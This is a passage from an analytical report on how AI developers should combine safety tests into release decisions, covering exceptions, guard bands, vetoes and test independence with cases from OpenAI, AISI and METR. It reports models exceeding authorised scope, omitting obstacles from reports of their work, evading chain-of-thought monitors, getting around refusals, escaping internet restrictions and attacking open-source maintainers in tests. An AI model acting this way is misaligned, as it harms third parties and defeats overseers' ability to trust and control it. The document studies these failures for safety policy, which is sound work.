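At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and recommends what to do. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, then decides. It can accept remaining risks and approve a release that the group has advised against. It can also decide without the group's participation because, as OpenAI puts it, the group can't "filibuster".

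The chief executive and the advisory group can each favour or oppose a release. In all four combinations, the outcome matches the chief executive's choice, so counting only these two, his Banzhaf index is 1 and the group's is 0. The group's formal independence is also limited, because OpenAI Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair.

The group may still have a lot of influence in practice. A chief executive who overrules its written advice takes responsibility for the consequences, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. The index measures only what happens when the group and the chief executive disagree and neither persuades the other.

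OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* that the committee would become an independent oversight body chaired by Zico Kolter. The framework doesn't say that the committee must approve each release, so a release can go ahead if the committee does nothing. After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI began requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before external release. OpenAI wrote in November that the advisory group "may" review these determinations and that the board's committee may oversee them.

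Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks don't make clear who has the final decision or a right of veto. They also scored each framework on whether the company had an executive dedicated to managing risk. Anthropic scored 75%, three companies scored 25%, and the median was zero. The scores are based on what companies have written down, so some may have better arrangements than they describe.

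### When exceptions outweigh the tests

A small number of exceptions can cancel most of the benefit of good tests. In the earlier example, a 2-of-3 rule caught 97.2% of dangerous models and missed 2.8%. Now suppose that the company releases 20% of the dangerous models it catches anyway, without the required safeguards. If m is the share that the tests miss and e is the share of flagged ones released by exception, the total share released is

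m + e × (1 − m) = 0.028 + 0.20 × 0.972 ≈ 0.222

About 22% of dangerous models get out, and the exceptions account for seven-eighths of them. The table shows which changes would help.

| Situation | Dangerous models released without the safeguards |
|---|---|
| 2-of-3 rule, 20% exceptions | 22.2% |
| Perfect tests, 20% exceptions | 20.0% |
| 2-of-3 rule, 10% exceptions | 12.5% |
| 2-of-3 rule, no exceptions | 2.8% |
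| 2-of-3 rule, 20% exceptions, and 10% of dangerous models never tested | 30.0% |

Perfect tests would reduce the total by only about two percentage points, while halving the exceptions would reduce it by almost ten. With tests this good, exceptions release more dangerous models than the tests miss once more than 2.9% of flagged dangerous models, or about one in 35, receive an exception. In the last row, the entry condition alone lets out 10% of dangerous models, four times as many as the tests miss.

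Some exceptions may still be justified, because tests also produce false alarms and people may be able to recognise some of them. If a company made exceptions for half of its false alarms but only 5% of the dangerous models it caught, false alarms would fall from 2.8% to 1.4% of safe models, while the share of dangerous models released would rise from 2.8% to 7.7%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and whether the company can tell false alarms from correct ones.

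A company will have little evidence that it can keep exceptions rare for dangerous models. Even if it somehow knew that the last five dangerous models it flagged had all stayed behind their safeguards, its true exception rate for such models could be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. Companies may also be most tempted to make exceptions based on competition for their most capable models, because they least want to hold those back.

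### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

Discretion can also make a rule stricter. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra with safeguards after finding that it met the Critical threshold, so dangerous capability alone did not rule out a release. But on 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of the model's behaviour in tests. The company had planned to release it in October.

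OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said GPT-6.1 Astra didn't reliably stay within what users had authorised or accurately report the work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes continued with a project without asking permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe.

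The model had become less prone to "laziness" when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and safe behaviour. Under a compensatory rule, the gain in persistence could have offset the other two results. OpenAI didn't allow that, so at least one of the failings worked like a veto.

(The decision is easy to confuse with OpenAI's pause in training a few days earlier. That followed an incident on 20 September, in which an agent got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI said that the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Mint.)

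The reports don't establish whether either failing alone would have been enough. Jain mentioned both together, and the accounts of the decision give no scores or cut-offs. But the two criteria are separate. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has one group of tests for obeying restrictions and another for deceiving users, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

The previous model had also set a high standard. OpenAI reported that, in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. A successor can't improve on 0%. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, relaying The Wall Street Journal, says that GPT-6.1 Astra had regressed on key safety measures. If OpenAI compared each model mainly with its predecessor,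 the same behaviour could look like progress after GPT-5.6 Sol and a failure after GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI released Terra in October and reported that it was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra, to stay within scope and to be honest about limitations and obstacles. These are close to the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short, but a comparison with an older model doesn't show whether Terra would have met the standard for Astra.

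OpenAI's next release gives some evidence about which failing mattered more. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The new model may have come from the one OpenAI withheld, because Asianet Newsable had reported that the company would keep the base model for further training. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has a section called "Blocker Deception", found that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work.

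So a model that reported on its work less fully than GPT-6 Astra was still acceptable for release. This suggests that weak reporting alone wasn't enough to stop a release, and that the scope failing may have been decisive for GPT-6.1 Astra. But GPT-6.1 Astra's reporting problem may have been worse. Leaving out an obstacle is also different from misdescribing what one has done, and OpenAI may have changed its standard between September and November.

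GPT-6.2 Astra had other regressions. It showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Its resistance to jailbreaks also declined at first, so OpenAI adjusted which requests the model refuses. Mowshowitz argued that similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. If he is right, the two models' behaviour may differ more than their scores do.

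The Preparedness Framework didn't clearly require OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Its thresholds are for dangerous abilities, and good behaviour counts as one kind of safeguard. For each way a misaligned model could cause severe harm, OpenAI can rely on one or more of five claims: that the model can't act autonomously, has good values, follows instructions, is under effective oversight, or lacks the access it would need. The September tests counted against the claims about values and instructions, but OpenAI could have argued that oversight and restricted access were enough. OpenAI chose a stricter standard than the framework clearly demanded, and could choose a more lenient one next time under the same framework.

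## Choosing a combination rule and safety margins

A good release rule should not permit a release because of one clear result, though one flag may be enough to stop or restrict it. Under OpenAI's three-test rule for hacking, one clear result could exempt a model from the safeguards for High capability, even if the other two tests flagged it.

The usual argument for this principle is that a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. That difference alone doesn't justify the principle, because a rule that reacts to every flag also produces many more false alarms.

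### What one flag and one clear are worth

The expected cost of a rule, per new model, is

expected cost = d × m × (cost of a miss) + (1 − d) × a × (cost of a false alarm)

where d is the share of new models that are dangerous, m is the share of dangerous models the rule misses, and a is the share of safe models that set off a false alarm. Suppose one new model in five is dangerous, and the developer uses the three independent tests from the earlier comparison of rules, each of which flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If a false alarm costs 1 unit, the rules cost this much per model:

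| Cost of a miss | All-must-flag | 2-of-3 | Any-flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 5.42 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

When a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the 2-of-3 rule has the lowest loss, so one flag should not be enough. When a miss is 100 times as bad, the any-flag rule has the lowest loss. The all-must-flag rule has the highest loss in both cases.

Before any tests, the odds that a model is dangerous are 1 to 4. Each flag multiplies those odds by nine, and each clear divides them by nine. After one flag and two clears, the odds are 1 to 36, so precautions are worthwhile if a miss is more than 36 times as bad as a false alarm. After two flags and one clear, the odds are 9 to 4, a 69% chance that the model is dangerous. Exempting it from precautions would then make sense only if a false alarm were more than 2.25 times as bad as a miss.

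So the half of the principle about clears is much safer than the half about flags. The same calculation for other shares of dangerous models shows where each half fails:

| Share of new models that are dangerous | One clear is enough if a miss is less than | One flag is enough if a miss is more than | The same, if each test covers a different danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.11 times as bad | 9 times as bad | 0.33 times as bad |
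| 20% | 0.44 times | 36 times | 1.3 times |
| 5% | 2.1 times | 171 times | 6.2 times |
| 1% | 11 times | 891 times | 32 times |

A rule that releases a model if any one test clears it can be enough when dangerous models are rare and missing one would do only moderate harm, as may be the case for small models far behind the frontier. Entry conditions already exempt most such models from the full tests. The rule is hard to defend for a frontier model.

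The last column matters most for real rules. If three tests measure the same ability, two clears are good evidence that the one flag was a mistake, but if they measure different dangers, two clears are little evidence about the danger that the third test flagged. The ratio at which one flag is enough then falls from 36 to 1.3, so a developer needs to be only slightly averse to misses to act on a single flag.

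Under an any-flag rule, every extra test adds false alarms, but a weak test can still be worth including if it covers a danger that the other tests don't. Suppose a developer adds a fourth test that catches half of dangerous models and wrongly flags 30% of safe ones. False alarms rise from 27.1% to 49.0%. If the first three tests already cover the danger, misses fall only from 0.1% to 0.05%. With one model in five dangerous, the fourth test is then worthwhile only if a miss is at least about 1,750 times as bad as a false alarm. If the fourth test is the only one that covers the danger, a miss needs to be only 2.4 times as bad.

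These calculations need numbers that nobody has. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to uncertain, safety-critical settings because some harms are hard to quantify. It describes *robust decision making* as one alternative, in which planners test each option against many plausible futures instead of one best guess. The table above is a crude version of this method. A developer that doesn't know whether 5% or 50% of its new models are dangerous can still see that exempting a model because one test cleared it is a bad idea in nearly every case the developer considers plausible.

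### Cheap precautions first

The burden of a false alarm depends on how the developer responds to a flag, so the developer can choose a first response light enough for one flag to justify.

Suppose that two more weeks of testing mean a loss of 1 unit, cancelling a release means a loss of 50, and a miss means a loss of 1,000. Given the odds after one flag and two clears, a response is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 36 times as bad as the response. The extra testing is clearly worthwhile, since a miss is 1,000 times as bad, but cancelling the release isn't, since a miss is only 20 times as bad. The first response should therefore be something the developer can undo, such as postponing the launch, limiting access to customers it has checked, or strengthening monitoring.

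This partly answers the complaint about delay. With three tests, 27.1% of safe models would wait two weeks unnecessarily, an average of about four days per safe model. OpenAI has accepted this kind of delay. In November, it wrote that its new requirements, including stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, slow its releases.

A flag should lead to restrictions on the model only if it is credible. If the test software crashed and recorded every attempt as a success, the resulting flag is no reason to restrict the model. But the testers should look for such faults just as hard when a test clears the model as when it flags it.

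METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for other developers, shows how to put this into a policy. Its biology threshold refers to three earlier models whose developers took precautions because they could not exclude serious danger. If a new model does about as well as those models on biology benchmarks, its developer presumes that it has reached the threshold, unless other evidence, such as a laboratory study, indicates otherwise. The developer therefore starts precautions based on scores alone and needs better evidence to end them. OpenAI followed a similar order with Astra, announcing in August that the model might be Critical and then running more evaluations before it decided.

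Some measures are useful only in this role. On 1 December 2026, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had proposed shared limits on AI capability. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed each limit. OpenAI wants to base the limits on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts how a text continues, and on other evaluations.

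According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Perplexity could still be a reasonable alarm, but it would be a poor reason to exempt a model, because a model can become much better at reasoning while its perplexity hardly changes.

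### Lifting the precautions

Suppose the odds that a model is dangerous start at 1 to 4, and one flag raises them to 9 to 4. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should keep the precautions until the odds are below 1 to 100. Three further independent clear results would be enough to lift the precautions, because they bring the odds down to 1 to 324.

If there is a 5% chance that a single fault stops all three further tests from raising an alarm, three clears divide the odds of danger by only about 15, which leaves a 13% chance that the model is dangerous. Running more tests of the same kind makes an all-clear result weaker evidence of safety. Ten clears out of ten would divide the odds by less than eight, because a safe model would usually set off at least one false alarm in ten tests, so the absence of any alarm starts to suggest a fault.

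Evidence that fails for different reasons reduces the chance that the model is dangerous. If the developer has a second set of three tests, with its own separate 5% chance of a fault, and the model passes these too, the chance of danger falls to about 1%. Passing a third such set lowers it to below 0.1%.

For biology, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) suggests different methods for different questions. Benchmarks and sample laboratory tasks show whether a model can do biological research by itself. Specialists who try to misuse the model can judge whether its ideas for a weapon would work. An *uplift study*, which compares what people achieve with and without the model, shows whether it helps non-experts solve practical problems. Any of these methods can give a misleading result, but they seldom all do so at once. For example, a model may have memorised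 a benchmark, while participants in an uplift study may not try very hard.

The Frontier Model Forum thinks that a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed the threshold, but admits that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence would. So a developer has to choose its own standard for lifting precautions, and should at least do so before it has the results.

METR's template also has a good example of an exemption. A developer may run lighter checks on a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has fully assessed, but only if the new model creates no new kinds of risk, scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and has no other known change that could make it materially more dangerous. This is an any-flag rule for danger, because failing any one of these conditions triggers the full assessment.

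### Conditions that deserve a veto

Even with reversible precautions, a developer still has to decide when to refuse a release altogether. Giving one test a veto is justified if the developer would refuse release after a failure on that test even with the best possible results on all the others.

Suppose a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and testers find a *universal jailbreak*, one method that gets past its safeguards on almost any question. Excellent honesty scores wouldn't make that model safe to release, so the jailbreak should block release by itself. A high score on one hacking quiz shouldn't, because a poor performance on realistic networks could change how the score should be interpreted. GPT-6.1 Astra's failure to stay within what users had authorised should probably block release by itself, at least for a model that works unsupervised.

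A veto can also apply to only one form of release. Under METR's template, a developer would never publish the weights of a model that had reached the biology threshold, because nobody can recall published weights, but it could offer the model through its own servers with safeguards.

If one test can block a launch by itself, people who want the launch will question its method, ask for reruns and adjust the model until it passes. Suppose the test catches 90% of the models it should stop, but pressure changes 30% of its flags to passes. It then catches only 63%. If the developer uses two independent tests like this, either of which can block the launch, together they catch 86% under the same pressure. Without pressure, adding the second test would raise false alarms from 10% to 19%, which is a reason to keep the list of vetoes short. It also helps to base the veto on the unsafe condition itself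 ("testers can get weapons advice out of this product") rather than on a score, since a developer can train for a score.

### Separate risks don't average out

A rule that averages hacking and biology scores lets a safe result in biology offset a dangerous one in hacking. This is a mistake because the harms a model might do in different fields add up. A low biology score means that biology adds little to the total, but it doesn't reduce the harm the model might do through hacking.

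Risk managers sometimes accept such trades. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which an organisation may accept a new risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction in another. That could apply to AI if a release reduced a danger, for instance by helping defenders repair flaws faster than attackers found them. But the developer would have to show that the release reduced harm in the world, and a model doesn't reduce harm by being bad at biology.

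According to the same paper, it is still unclear in frontier AI whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments that developers can sign to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, comes close to answering this. Signatories must determine whether each identified risk and the overall risk are acceptable, and they may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. On a plain reading, a single unacceptable risk is enough to stop a developer from proceeding, and so is an unacceptable overall risk.

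The second condition covers cases where no single risk triggers a veto but the total risk is too high. For example, a developer might accept five independent risks that each have a 1% chance of leading to disaster, but the chance of at least one disaster is 4.9%. The Code doesn't prescribe how to judge the total. METR's template mentions setting limits on outcomes as one method, such as a maximum yearly chance that a model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. Hacking and loss of control could both contribute to that outcome, so the developer would have to count them together.

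Averaging is fine when several tests measure the same ability, because their random errors partly cancel. To decide whether to average, a developer can ask whether a model that did very well on one test and badly on the others would still be dangerous. If it would, the tests need separate cut-offs.

### Guard bands

Every measured score has some error, so a model can score below a cut-off when its true ability is above it. A *guard band* is a margin that makes the rule act before the score reaches the cut-off:

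act if score ≥ cut-off − z × s

Here s is the standard error of the score and z sets the confidence level. For one-sided 95% confidence, z is 1.645. With a standard error of 3.3 points, the band is 1.645 × 3.3, or about 5.4 points. The developer rounds this up to the next half point and acts 5.5 points before the cut-off. If a model's true score is exactly at the cut-off, the developer will then fail to act at most 5% of the time, instead of half the time.

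A standard error of 3.3 points is what GPT-5.2-Codex had on CVE-Bench, with 89 successful runs out of 102, if the runs were independent. If OpenAI used a fixed cut-off of 90 or 91 runs, as its later results suggest, a guard band would have made the test flag from 85 or 86. GPT-5.2-Codex would have been comfortably inside. That would have changed the outcome only if Cyber Range also flagged the model, which OpenAI didn't disclose. (If three runs on one challenge are worth no more than one, the band should be 9.4 points.)

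Small tests need wide bands. In the invented example at the start, a model that solved 29 of 50 exercises (58%) cleared because the cut-off was 60%. The standard error is about 7 points and the band is 11.4 points, so the model should clear only if it solves 24 or fewer.

A guard band causes more false alarms. With a standard error of 3.3 points, a test without a band would flag a model that is truly 10 points below the cut-off about once in 800 attempts. With the band, the test flags it 9% of the time, and if three such tests feed an any-flag rule, the rule flags it 24% of the time. A developer that finds this intolerable can measure more precisely. Four times as many independent exercises would halve the band to 2.7 points, and this model would then almost never be flagged. Pooling tests also improves precision. The average of three equally precise tests of one ability needs a band of 3.1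 points if their errors are independent, or 4.4 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

A guard band doesn't help if the cut-off moves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers measure added risk against different baselines, including their own previous model and competitors' models, and warns of a "boiling frog" effect in which the total rises unnoticed. If each of five successive models scores 4 points above the last, each is within 5.5 points of its predecessor, but the fifth is 20 points above the original baseline.

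### Margins in the EU Code and in company frameworks

Chance is only one source of error, and often not the largest. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires a safety margin that accounts for three others. The model may become more capable after the assessment. The assessment may have failed to bring out the model's full ability, or similar assessments may have been wrong in the past. Safeguards may also fail because people get around them or switch them off.

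The Code gives no size or formula for the margin. A developer could start by adding an allowance for each problem to the guard band:

margin = z × s + u + g

where u is the number of points by which testers typically underestimate a model, and g is the gain it expects from better tools before the next assessment. Suppose that when the developer retested earlier models with better tools, their scores rose by 4 points on average, and that it expects another 3 points of improvement. With 5.5 points for chance, the margin is 12.5 points, more than half of which has nothing to do with sampling error. More runs would not reduce that part.

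For some tests, the margin should be a ratio rather than a number of points. METR's template, for example, sets its hacking threshold where a model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a typical human expert eight hours, and errors in task length are more naturally ratios. If the typical error is a factor of 1.5, 95% confidence requires a margin of a factor of about 1.9, so the developer should act at roughly four hours. If it also expects better tools to double the length of task the model can do before the next assessment, it should act at roughly two hours.

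A simple way to build a margin into safeguards is to check whether they would still meet the developer's limit if one layer failed completely. Suppose the limit is 0.5% of attacks, and three independent layers each let through 10%. Only 0.1% get past all three, which meets the limit. If one layer fails, however, 1% get through, so the design has no margin. After an incident in July showed that OpenAI could not rely on sandboxes alone, it described its protections similarly, as layers that reduce dependence on any single safeguard.

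Published frameworks mostly fall short of this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers' thresholds often lack the margins that regulatory documents require. METR's template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), repeats the Code's list of uncertainties and includes a promise of an appropriate margin for each risk, but the developer chooses its size. In a November 2025 revision, METR added that it didn't believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels.

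One reason for the gap is that many thresholds are descriptions rather than numbers, so a developer can't subtract a 5.5-point margin from them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, compared the 2025 frameworks of five companies with the Code. It found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds were mainly qualitative, with no clear link to particular tests. xAI had numerical thresholds, but the institute found that they weren't tied to threat scenarios or specific safeguards. Assuming 1,000 independent questions, a guard band would have lowered xAI's limit on dishonesty from 50% to 47.4%, making the rule more exact but not noticeably safer.

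Older industries set their limits in terms of harm. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. In the UK's nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

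A developer could try to express its release rule in the same way. If 20% of new models are dangerous, its tests miss 5.1% of those, and a missed model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, each new model carries a risk of about 1 in 10,000. That equals the nuclear industry's upper limit, but an AI catastrophe could be much worse than one death. Nobody has good grounds for the 1% figure, however. Capability thresholds don't require one, but they leave unclear how much risk a developer has accepted.

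The nuclear example is also useful because it leaves a space between its limits. A common approach to risks that are neither intolerable nor negligible is to reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable. A release rule can have a similar middle zone for results too close to support either finding.

### When one reversal would change the finding

A developer can find that zone by checking whether reversing any one test result would change its finding. Under a 3-of-5 rule, this happens only when exactly two or three tests flag the model. A model with two flags is exempt, but one more would make it count as dangerous, and a model with three flags would become exempt if it lost one. In general, a single test can change the finding under a k-of-n rule when there are k − 1 or k flags.

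Fragile cases should go to further testing, with precautions in place until it is finished. For five independent tests with the usual 90% detection and 10% false-alarm rates, the ordinary 3-of-5 rule misses 0.86% of dangerous models. If the developer exempts a model without further testing only when at most one test flags it, that first step misses 0.05%, but 8.1% of safe models have to wait for more tests. An any-flag rule would hold up 41% of safe models, so further testing of fragile cases handles false alarms much better when several tests measure one ability.

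Releasing a model without further review if it gets at most one flag would be a bad rule for separate dangers. A model that is dangerous only in the way one of the five tests measures would be released this way 69% of the time. So a developer that tests for several dangers, each in several ways, needs one rule within each danger and another across them. It can count or pool the results within each danger and check whether the finding is fragile, then apply precautions if any danger is flagged.

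Under an any-flag rule, this check marks every exemption as fragile, because changing any one clear result to a flag would overturn it. If every fragile exemption required further testing, the testing would never end. It is better to consider only plausible reversals, which guard bands already do by turning near misses into flags. If two tests share software or testers, the developer should reverse both results at once. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a finding survives the reversal of any two results only if all five tests agree.

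More testing won't always settle a close result. Suppose GPT-5.2-Codex's true success rate is 87.3%, the same as in the test, and the cut-off is 90 runs out of 102, or 88.2%. Even if the runs were independent, OpenAI would need about 3,100 of them to make the guard band as narrow as the gap between those two rates. Before doing extra runs, a developer should decide how many to do and what happens if the result is still too close. In that case the precautions should stay, because a miss is the worse mistake.

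People who have to use such a rule may object that it replaces judgment with arithmetic, and they are partly right, since a cut-off chosen in spring may make little sense by autumn. The rule can still leave room for judgment by letting experts treat a model as dangerous when the rule would exempt it, while requiring new evidence before they exempt a model that the rule has flagged. Their discretion then works like one more test under an any-flag rule. If they recognise half of the dangerous models that the tests miss, they halve the misses, and their mistakes can only add false alarms.

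## Keeping the tests independent and the decision open to checking

Even with a sensible combination rule and wide guard bands, a developer can release a dangerous model if one fault spoils all its tests. Extra tests help only if they go wrong for different reasons. To check this, a developer can take its tests in pairs and ask what single mistake would lead both to clear a dangerous model.

### What tests have in common

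The same people often build several tests. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that an error in the network's router let the models disguise their connections as internal ones and skip the first stage of the break-in. Every run contained this error, so the 12 successes were not independent pieces of evidence, and more runs would have been just as misleading on this point.

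A set-up error can also make a model look less able than it is. AISI once ran a hacking test that it had accidentally made impossible to solve. Having a person first solve each test in exactly the form the model will get catches impossible tasks, but it may not catch unintended shortcuts. To catch those, the developer needs a second test from a different builder.

Two tests from one outside firm share a builder, so they aren't fully independent. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had mistakenly received internet access in a test with Irregular and had broken into a real website with the same name as the exercise's fictional company. If a firm tests models for several developers, one such mistake could affect all their safety reports.

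Tests can also share their material. The usual remedy is private tasks that the developer replaces regularly. For example, OpenAI built a newer set of browser flaws after Astra got a perfect score on the old one. OpenAI took a similar precaution in its fixed set of jailbreak tests, where half the prompts came from an attacking model it had not used to generate training data. A model that had only learned the familiar attacks would do worse on that half. Readers can't inspect private tasks, so someone outside the company should inspect them.

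A limit on computing power that all the tests share is harder to notice, because every test looks normal. AISI found that raising the usual limits changes how capable a model appears. If a developer applies the same limit to ten tests, all ten may understate the model's abilities. At least one test should therefore have a much higher limit, even if that means running fewer exercises.

Tests that use the same method can all miss the same thing. In July, during an AISI test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, reran the situation in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack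 would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in that comparison often attacked in situations where they had said an attack would harm real people. A developer that only asked its models questions would have learned that they could recognise the harm, but not whether they would cause it.

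Some questions need tests with people. AISI did not measure how much the models in the Zero Energy test could help a human attacker, so even 12 successes out of 12 don't show this. An uplift study with human participants could measure it.

OpenAI and AISI both use language models to grade many of their tests. AISI's report *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that its tools sometimes missed the model's statements that its environment was simulated, because the model reasoned so differently from earlier ones. A grader that worked well on one generation of models can therefore fail on the next, in every test that uses it.

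People can check the grader by reading a random sample of the runs it cleared, but ruling out rare, serious behaviour requires a very large sample. If they read 100 cleared runs and find no mistakes, the grader's error rate on cleared runs is probably below 3%. In OpenAI's simulation of its employees' coding sessions, Astra received serious flags in 0.063% of tasks. To show that the grader missed no more than that, people would have to read about 4,800 cleared runs without finding a mistake. It takes less work to add a second grader from another company's model family and have people read the runs on which the two disagree.

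Finally, the tests share an incentive. If the same team delivers and tests the model, everyone on it benefits from a passing result. A separate testing team with its own manager helps, but it still works for the company. Outside testers may also bring skills the company lacks. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but then combined them with a way of hijacking the AI itself, and the full attack worked about half the time.

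### Two tests of Astra with opposite results

OpenAI's test of whether Astra would go after off-limits targets was a *honeypot*, a trap that offers a tempting shortcut. The model had to solve some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI had hidden a second copy of the answer in a nearby service outside the assignment. Breaking into that service took effort, but no more than some of the easier exercises. A well-behaved model should leave the service alone no matter how often it fails at the assigned problem.

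AISI was testing for *supply-chain attacks*, in which an attacker tampers with software that the target depends on. It used a language model to write 100 scenarios and ran each one five times, for up to 200 turns. In most, the model being tested started with a summary of earlier failed attempts at a hacking exercise. In one published example, it had already spent more than 19 hours on the exercise. The model had internet access, apparently by accident. Another AI model, usually Anthropic's Opus 5, simulated the rest of the world, so no real person or system was at risk.

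| | OpenAI's honeypot | AISI's supply-chain test |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Break into a planted service nearby | Slip malicious code into an outside project |
| Stated limits | The service was not an assigned target | A list of permitted networks, without the internet |
| People to deceive | None | The project's maintainers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.4% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

The exact AISI percentages come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), which also reports that GPT-5.5 never completed an attack. In both tests, the safeguards that normally block hacking were either off or monitoring without blocking.

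So Astra was much better than its predecessor in one test and much worse in the other. Chance can't explain this, because the gap in AISI's test is about four standard errors even if the five runs of each scenario count as a single observation. AISI's choice of scenarios can't explain it either. AISI picked out ten scenarios in which Astra had behaved worst in early testing, and Astra completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs on those ten. If the 29.2% includes these scenarios, removing them would lower it only to about 27%.

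Ability may explain part of the gap. To complete an attack, a model had to create a false identity, pass simulated tests meant to block automated users, and persuade a maintainer to accept its code. Many runs ended before the model had done all this. A more capable model will get further with the same inclination, so Sol may have been more willing than 6.3% suggests. That isn't very comforting, because to do damage a model needs both ability and inclination.

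A more critical explanation is that OpenAI taught Astra to avoid mistakes OpenAI already knew about. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this a "whack-a-mole approach" and points out that Astra's advantage over Sol is greatest in the honeypot, which OpenAI based on the Hugging Face incident, and smaller in broader tests.

The post has a point but overstates it. It says that Astra and Sol received mild flags almost equally often in OpenAI's coding simulation, but OpenAI's figures are 13.6% and 19.5% of tasks. Astra also did better on two tests that OpenAI built after it finished training the model. In one, a second AI refused permission for an action, and Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the other, Sol tried to get around warnings and access errors in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. That is a large improvement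 in situations OpenAI hadn't trained for, though 19% is still high.

Astra may also have attacked because it believed that nothing in AISI's test was real. It sometimes gave this as its reason. But it also attacked targets that it had earlier called probably real, and some of its evidence was wrong. In one run, it took a 64-character code for a fake because it had counted only 63 characters. Astra also attacked more often when the simulation was more realistic, in 29.2% of runs compared with 12% in an earlier version. The two versions differ in other ways, so the rise doesn't measure the effect of realism, but we would expect the rate to fall if poor realism had caused the attacks.

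### When two tests point in opposite directions

A release rule should not average these results, because the tests measure different dangers. A model's restraint toward a planted service does not protect an open-source maintainer. Sol's two rates average 31% and Astra's 15%, so averaging would make Astra look twice as safe, even though it completed supply-chain attacks more than four times as often.

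The flag should therefore stand until somebody explains it, and meanwhile the developer should take precautions against that danger. AISI's results suggest some easy ones. In the ten worst scenarios, adding a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope cut completed attacks from 26 in 50 to 4 in 49. Astra also asked for permission in 82% of those runs. An automatic reply always told it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it took that as permission. A developer could make the automatic reply a refusal, or have a person answer.

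Next, the developer should rerun AISI's scenarios with the normal safeguards switched on. Souly and colleagues think those safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. If the rerun confirms this, the developer may have grounds for release, but it should state that it is relying on the safeguards.

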